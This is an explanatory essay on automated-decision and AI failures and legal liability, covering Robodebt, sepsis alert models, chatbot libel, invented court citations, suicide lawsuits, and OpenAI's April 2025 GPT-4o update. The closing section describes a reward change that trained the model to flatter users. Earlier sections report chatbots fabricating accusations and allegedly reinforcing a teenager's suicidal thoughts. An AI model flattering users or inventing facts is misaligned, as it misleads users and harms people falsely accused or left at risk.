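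The commission also criticised individual ministers. Scott Morrison, later prime minister, took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister a few weeks after reading that averaging would need new legislation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the commission's finding that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why that advice had disappeared. Morrison has rejected the finding. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for the department from 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

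### The cost, and who gets compensation

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It collected the money by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts. The court refers to "many documented cases" of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt claim.

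In 2015 the government expected its package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the largest part, to save $1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme has instead cost the government more than $2.4 billion. In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, and later that year settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. That settlement, which the court approved in 2021, gave the victims about $112 million.

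The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. Some of the victims sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In law this is misfeasance in public office, which is much harder to prove than negligence. The parties agreed on a new settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $475 million in compensation on top of the earlier sum, plus up to $73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on what individual officials knew, although the judge thought that if they were liable, the government would easily have been liable too.

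People who paid towards an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show the claim harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may pay much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are due to start in mid-2028.

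About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, fewer than a third of the number with unlawful debts. Those who did not register get nothing. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. The 2015 pilots support that objection, because they showed that many people on benefits do not answer official letters.

The settlement also excludes people who received a Robodebt letter, sent in their payslips and then got a debt based on their real income. They bore the same burden of proof as everyone else, but their debts did not rely on averaging. The settlement compensates people for the false averaging and its consequences, but not for the months they may have spent looking for old payslips.

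### How literal was it?

The hypothetical is right about one thing, the machine's rigidity. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as calling the automation "extremely rigid", with no ability to depart from its defined actions. Those actions were the wrong ones, so in that sense Robodebt was a nationwide specification error.

Robodebt's software correctly applied a formula that officials had substituted for the statute. The statute required the use of actual fortnightly income, so a machine that followed it to the letter would have found no debt in the example above. The usual remedy for a machine that enforces rules literally is to give it more discretion or a better grasp of the rule's purpose, but Robodebt's victims needed only the ordinary application of the law.

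The Dutch childcare benefits affair comes closer to the hypothetical. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud or overpayment. If a parent had left out a document or failed to pay a small share of the childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They read the statute as all or nothing, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Officials and judges enforced the rules literally, while software mainly helped officials decide whom to check. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government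 resigned the following month.

Robodebt did not need a learning system, since a pocket calculator can do its central calculation. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it was "not technically an AI system". The AI Incident Database lists it anyway. That is defensible, since the harm came from an automated decision about people, but it means that a count of AI incidents can include failures that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have prevented.

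Sun also sums up the commission's main message as a call for a human in the loop. The scheme's history suggests that this would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff still relied on the annual figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. When the online system failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary workers, and averaging continued. Automation let the department send 20,000 notices a week, but human staff with the same instructions produced the same kind of debt.

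Bostrom's paperclip maximiser resists anyone who tries to change its goal. There were many attempts to correct Robodebt too, but people who had promised savings to Cabinet resisted them because they did not want to give up those savings. The comparison is limited, since they did stop after the Solicitor-General's advice, which a paperclip maximiser would have ignored. But a hypothetical with only a rule and a machine leaves out the conduct of officials, such as leaving a legal opinion in draft.

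Only two of the 57 recommendations in the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal specifically with automated decision-making. One would have the government publish the rules its software uses so that independent experts can check them, and the other would create or empower a body to audit automated decisions. Thirteen are about how government lawyers give, finish and share their advice. Another recommendation would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law.

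Publishing the rules would help with errors that are hard to see from outside, like those in the bankruptcy tools. It would have helped less with averaging, because the welfare charities had worked out the method and explained it to the minister within months of the full launch. The government accepted nearly all the recommendations, some only in principle. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

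## The doctor who follows or rejects an AI's advice, and a sepsis alarm

After Robodebt, many people called for a human in the loop. Medical AI usually has one already, because the software gives advice and a doctor decides whether to follow it. An influential legal hypothetical is about when that doctor is liable.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) builds its hypothetical from three facts: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it. Each has two possible answers, which gives eight scenarios. The three legal scholars later illustrated the scheme with a patient who has chronic migraines. The standard treatment is a drug they call Oldrug. Another, Newdrug, has done well against migraine in observational studies, but it can have severe side effects and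 regulators have approved it only for cancer patients.

| AI recommends | Is it right? | Doctor | Drug given | Patient | Doctor's expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldrug (standard) | Yes | Follows | Oldrug | Recovers | None |
| Oldrug (standard) | Yes | Rejects | Newdrug | Injured | Liable |
| Oldrug (standard) | No | Follows | Oldrug | Injured | None |
| Oldrug (standard) | No | Rejects | Newdrug | Recovers | None |
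| Newdrug | Yes | Follows | Newdrug | Recovers | None |
| Newdrug | Yes | Rejects | Oldrug | Injured | None |
| Newdrug | No | Follows | Newdrug | Injured | Liable |
| Newdrug | No | Rejects | Oldrug | Recovers | None |

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused an injury. Four of the patients recover, so they have no claim. Among the other four, the doctor is liable only for prescribing Newdrug, whatever the AI recommended. The doctor rejected the AI's advice in one of the two "liable" rows and followed it in the other.

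Under negligence law, a doctor who follows an AI's unusual but better advice risks a lawsuit if the treatment goes badly, but is safe if they ignore it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded the legally safest way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool". This gives doctors a reason to ignore the advice that could improve care most.

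The standard of care can change if competent doctors come to rely on an AI system. Following its bad advice may then become defensible, and rejecting its good advice may become negligent. The second change will probably take longer, because American courts generally protect doctors who follow the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession, even if that practice is old-fashioned.

Jurors may accept a doctor's reliance on AI advice more readily than legal doctrine does. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the story, all ending in harm. Participants tended to find it reasonable to follow the AI's nonstandard advice, which is the case in the seventh row. They were less sure about doctors who rejected such advice. The experiment is weak evidence about verdicts because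 real jurors also hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions, and most claims settle before reaching a jury.

### An alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

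*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

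With the threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The alerts were right in 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight. Doctors had already started antibiotics in time in all but 183 of those, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whom the alert could have helped.

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests another cause. The model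 treated antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

Michigan's result was in line with the meta-analysis, which pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

### How drift works

The Michigan data end before the COVID-19 pandemic, so they show a model that performed poorly in normal conditions. A different kind of failure followed, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the chair of the hospital committee that made the decision, attributes the decision to drift, which it calls dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, so they no longer matched the data used to develop the model.

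In a simplified example with invented numbers, developers find in old records that fever often goes with bacterial sepsis, so they build an alarm that sounds for every patient with a fever. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a fever, and 30 of those have bacterial sepsis. The alarm is right 30% of the time, and the nurses can cope with 100 checks. Then a virus raises the number of patients with a fever to 300, but still only 30 have bacterial sepsis, so the alarm is right 10% of the time. The software hasn't changed, and it still catches the same 30 patients. But the nurses now have three times as many checks to do, and if they start skipping some, patients with sepsis will go untreated.

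The evidence that this happened in Michigan is weaker than the example's fame suggests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. But hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and more of them may really have needed attention. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. They add that even accurate alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

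Slower drift in a model's performance is easier to measure. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. On patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed about one more case for every 11 patients with sepsis and raised about seven more false alarms for every 89 patients without it. A doctor on a ward would hardly notice a change of that size.

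Finlayson and colleagues list many other causes. A routine update to the records software can change what a variable means, a city hospital can take over rural practices with different patients, and a change in what insurers pay for can lead doctors to record sepsis more often. The AI can also change the people who use it. In one example, radiologists who relied too much on mammography software became worse at detecting disease themselves.

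### What the doctor's decision leaves out

None of this fits the eight scenarios very well. An alert tells staff to check a patient for sepsis, and checking is standard care. If the doctor dismisses a correct alert and the patient is injured, the case falls in the second row of the table, and the doctor is liable. The result is the same whether one alert in four is right or one in 25. Yet anyone judging the doctor would want to know how many false alerts came before this one, and who decided to accept them.

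The 1,709 missed cases are even harder to place. The model raised no alert, so the doctor had no advice to follow or reject. One could treat the silence as advice to carry on as usual, which would put these cases in the third row, where the patient is injured and the doctor, the only defendant in the scheme, is not liable.

Drift is missing for a related reason. It is a change in how often the AI is right, which can't be seen in a scenario about one patient. Most of the important choices are also made weeks or years before a nurse dismisses an alert. People buy the model, perhaps relying on the seller's own figures, decide whether to test it on local patients, and pick the score that triggers an alert. They also either keep checking the results or don't.

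Price and colleagues knew that these choices mattered. AuntMinnie notes that their article also urged doctors to make sure that outside AI products are "rigorously vetted before procurement". But their scheme, which later studies took up, leaves these choices out. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a cross-national randomised trial, again varies the type of care and the doctor's response to the AI.

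Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague analysed 51 malpractice cases that alleged physical injury from AI or other software. In most of them, according to an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, the software was defective or malfunctioning, and one example is a hospital that failed to update it. Other claims accused doctors of making careless decisions with software, so the scheme's question does arise, but it is not the main one in these cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

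### Better alarms, still mostly false

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. The new model also tended to identify sepsis hours before the patient met the clinical criteria.

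Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many cases or swamp its staff with alerts, which is a strong argument for local testing.

The headline accuracy also depends on the unit of analysis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when the unit is a whole hospital stay, which counts as a success if the model ever flags the right patient. When each score was evaluated separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

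The good results came from four health systems that all adjusted the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how it performs at a hospital that skips this step. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert might itself prompt those orders, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

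### Recalls and monitoring rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Most AI devices it allows onto the market go through the 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the product prospectively on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of them. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall, even after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and year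 of clearance.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. The most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43, was usage, meaning that people had used the device in ways the manufacturer did not expect. That fits the sepsis story, in which much depends on what staff do with an alert. With so few recalls, though, the estimates are very uncertain.

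Recall counts can miss problems. A recall happens only after someone notices a problem, so a product that nobody monitors can have a clean record. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. Some widely used products may never enter the count. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, the company of one of Finlayson's co-authors, announced the first 510(k) clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. If it was the first, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's alarm for years without such a clearance, and FDA recall figures would not show the alarm's failures.

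News-based records would probably also miss the sepsis cases that an alarm fails to flag, because a death in such a case looks like any other hospital death. It took a study of 38,455 hospital stays to reveal the pattern. Atherton's 2026 roundup for the AI Incident Database does include a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023, but that event has a date, a patient and an identifiable device.

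Rules on monitoring have moved slowly. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft in October 2026, and that the agency listed finishing it among its priorities for the next 12 months. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which clearance expires unless the company produces confirming data.

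### Adding the hospital and the vendor

Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021), writing in the *Milbank Quarterly*, add the missing defendants by considering health systems and the designers of algorithms alongside doctors. Under existing American law, a hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses but not the many doctors who work as independent contractors. It also has a duty to check the competence of the doctors it admits to its staff, and a court might extend that duty to the software it buys. Vendors are harder to sue because courts have tended to treat such software as a service that merely supports a doctor's decision, so the stricter rules for defective products don't apply.

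Price and Cohen, who helped write the scheme, propose the most direct fix in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023). They argue that AI systems vary so much from place to place that the usual doctrines give nobody the right incentives. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur within them, provided the hospital can get the information it needs to adapt and monitor the system. If the developer keeps that information secret, they think the developer should be liable.

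In a revised hypothetical, a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies. In the first version, the hospital has tested the alarm and knows that one alert in four is right. In the second, it has never tested the alarm, and one alert in 25 is right. In the third, the vendor refused to give the hospital the information it needed to monitor the alarm. The original scheme makes the doctor liable in all three. Under Price and Cohen's proposal, the hospital would normally pay in the first two and the vendor in the third.

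The scheme can be repaired by including some history in its facts, but this makes it more complicated. Adding three yes-or-no facts (whether the hospital tested the system, whether it kept monitoring it, and whether the vendor shared what it knew) turns eight scenarios into 64, which may be why people use the short version. A patient would still have to prove that a better alarm would have made a difference, which is difficult because doctors often suspect sepsis before the software flags it.

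Much would depend on what counts as necessary information. Michigan's researchers measured the accuracy of a proprietary model from its scores and their own patients' records, so a vendor could argue that hospitals already have what they need. But to predict whether a new virus or a software update will make the model less accurate, a hospital has to know what the model relies on. Hospitals can adjust Epic's second version locally, which would probably shift more of the responsibility to them.

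The health systems that tested Epic's models had researchers who could do the work, but a small rural hospital may have none. Faced with broad liability, it might pay for outside testing or switch the alarm off. It is unclear whether its patients would be worse off without the alarm, because Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the new alarm saves lives.

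## The chatbot that says something false, and what chatbots have been sued for

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it if it tells someone else something false about them. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who specialises in free speech, wrote the best-known legal analysis of this. In his central case, a user asks a chatbot about a named person, and it replies that the person committed a crime that never happened. Volokh asks whether that person can sue the company behind the chatbot.

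The hypothetical in *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) came very close to real events, whereas nobody has found a driverless car choosing its victim. In March 2023, Volokh asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about some people in the news. According to the journalism magazine CJR, it answered that a public figure, whom Volokh calls only R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and it supported this with a Reuters quotation that did not exist. By the time Volokh worked through the law in the paper that August, Mark Walters, an American radio host, had already sued OpenAI over a similar answer.

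Chatbots run on language models, programs trained to continue a text with likely words. A report of a guilty plea has a familiar form, so the model can supply a name, a charge and a quotation even when no source supports them. People in the industry call this hallucination. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), an article in the same journal as Volokh's, uses terms like this but warns that the software does not act consciously or with purpose.

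### What the libel case tests

Libel is a false written statement that damages someone's reputation. Volokh's case separates several things that the person suing may have to establish.

Libel law requires publication, which only means communicating the statement to somebody other than the person it is about, so an answer shown to a single user can be enough. A federal statute, Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Volokh argues that it does not protect AI companies here, because their own software composed the accusation.

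Another question is whether a disclaimer protects the company. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had a notice under the prompt box that it might display inaccurate information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from Volokh's article, explains that such a notice cannot work as a contractual waiver because, although users may give up their own right to sue over errors, the person accused of fraud never agreed to anything. Volokh also argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong, since people do act on rumours.

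Fault is harder to establish. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A private person usually has to show only negligence. No employee of an AI company reads an answer before the user does, so it is not obvious who could have known it was false. Volokh argues that the company knows once R.R. reports the false guilty plea, so it could be at fault if it then does nothing to stop its chatbot from repeating the claim. For negligence, he compares the chatbot to a badly designed product. A company could have its software check that a quotation exists before displaying it, which might have caught the invented Reuters quote.

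Volokh concedes that this could be costly, because lay judges and juries would have to decide which technical designs are feasible. He points out that they already do that for cars and medicines. However, a car's brakes are easier to test than a model's tendency to falsely accuse people of crimes.

### How Walters lost

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement.

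OpenAI first asked the Georgia court to throw out the claim. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that it argued ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher, and that no listener had believed the accusation. Judge Tracie Cason refused in a single page with little explanation. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

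The first was her finding that "a reasonable reader" in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, as quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong, and he soon established that the accusation was false.

The second was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. The judge replied that under this argument no company could operate such a model, "no matter the care it took", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog. That would be strict liability, not negligence. She also held that Walters was a public figure and had not shown actual malice.

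The third was damages. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction first, and he had not.

The case was a poor test of Volokh's theory. The judge's first and third reasons would not have applied if ChatGPT had written the same sentence about an unknown accountant, and an employer had believed it and withdrawn a job offer. Her argument about fault would still defeat a claim that every error is negligent, but it would not answer an accountant who had already complained to OpenAI twice and been ignored, or who could point to a particular missing safeguard. The decision also came from a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts.

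The ruling and the article differ most on disclaimers. Volokh denies that they rule out liability, while the judge gave them real weight. But her ruling concerned one experienced journalist who had several reasons to doubt the chatbot's output, so she did not hold that a disclaimer alone protects the company regardless of who reads it.

### Invented cases in court papers

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over an injury, and the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

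In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them for the original error, for failing to check it, and for then standing by it.

Technically, this is the same failure as the Reuters quotation. Riehl doubted the answer and checked it, which helped OpenAI win, but the lawyers in *Mata* did not check and were fined. Both courts treated checking as the user's job. That is reasonable for lawyers, who have a professional duty to read what they cite, but less reassuring for someone in R.R.'s position, who has no control over whether a stranger checks.

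Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions like *Mata*. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so his collection leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the file on 12 October, when it had 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. But the number of entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

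The overall quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin had recorded 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. The latest figures will probably grow, because he is still adding older decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of those additions must have been decisions from before October. But at the present pace the fourth quarter would end at around 200, and it would take a very large number of late additions to reverse the trend. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

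He may well be right. Nobody knows how many court papers people write with AI, so nobody can calculate the rate of fabrications, but use is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rises while detected fabrications fall, the rate is probably falling too. The count doesn't show whether other errors are replacing them. Hicks warns about arguments that cite real cases but subtly damage the client's position, and a judge who looked up the citation would find nothing wrong with it.

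### Who was supposed to check

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. Atherton gives the event one line in the roundup for the AI Incident Database. The lawyers in *Mata* had a poor research subscription, but a firm of Sullivan & Cromwell's size can afford to look up every case. It is more likely that nobody did, or that somebody did it in too little time, since lawyers tend to write emergency motions in a hurry.

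Lawyers who use specialist AI tools still need to check the output. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which is sold by Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw. In April 2026, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Such tools look up documents before they answer, which should reduce made-up content, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33%. The tools have probably improved since then.

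Some people may get AI answers without setting out to use a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

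Judges are the last check on invented citations, and they can miss them too. Atherton lists an Indian company-law tribunal that reportedly relied on AI-invented precedents in a matter dated August 2024. Someone has to read each cited case, and AI speeds up writing briefs without giving anyone more time to read them. Uber had likewise relied on a human check in Tempe, a single operator who was rarely supervised.

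As at Cruise, what people said afterwards also affected the consequences. In February 2026, one appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have fined her less if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026, another fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalties might have been lighter if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct their brief.

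A statement written with AI can be improper in court even if every sentence in it is true. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), relaying another Guardian report, describes a police officer who fed interviews with a mother into Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

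### Harm that builds up over months

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide resemble libel cases even less. The families mostly complain about how the chatbot treated the user over weeks or months, not that it said something false about somebody.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* she alleged negligence, a defective product and wrongful death, among other things. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

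In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and she accepted the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. A headline at the time, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, made the ruling sound more final than it was. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that the app caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether it did.

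Volokh had taken the opposite side on speech, arguing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that AI output deserves as much protection as the New York Times. That protection does not defeat every libel claim, because the law has long made an exception for false statements of fact. But it could matter much more in a case like Garcia's, and might defeat her claim, because a sentence such as "I understand how you feel" may be harmful in context without being false.

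Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT began as a homework helper and over several months became his confidant, confirmed his darkest thoughts and gave him information about suicide methods (Los Angeles Times, 2025; Courthouse News). They also allege that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

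OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the messages contain, since a chatbot could give correct advice a hundred times over thousands of messages and still do harm in the others. Counting good or bad sentences therefore does not settle whether OpenAI is responsible.

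Legal scholars had considered this kind of harm. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* covered wrongful death as well as defamation in 2023, and Volokh ended his article with tentative remarks about negligence. But his main case is one answer to one question, and a reader who starts from it will naturally look for a false sentence.

### What OpenAI rewarded in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. Users found that it flattered them, endorsed bad plans and validated anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published an explanation on 2 May.

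According to that explanation, part of training a model involves scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more answers like those that score well. The score combines several signals, and the company decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

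In a hypothetical case, a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model could either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

| Reply | Main score | Thumbs-up score | Total if the main score counts for 80% | Total if it counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The two replies are the same in the last two columns, but the weights differ, and training now favours the flattering reply. This is a specification error because the company rewarded the wrong thing in training and the model learned to do it.

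Organisational choices let the error through. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery among those it used to decide on a launch. It had only the testers' unease to weigh against the favourable results, and it went with the results. The trial was a weak safeguard in any case, because it measured what users liked, and a flattering model would do well on that measure if users like being flattered.

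The update cannot explain Adam Raine's death, which came two weeks before it. Seven further lawsuits, filed in November 2025, allege that OpenAI originally released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to Fortune (2025). The Raines likewise allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The families allege a deliberate choice that lasted about a year, rather than the mistake of a few days that OpenAI has admitted. The April episode makes their claim more plausible, because it shows that training can produce this behaviour and that OpenAI's tests could miss it, but it is not evidence of what happened in Adam's conversations.

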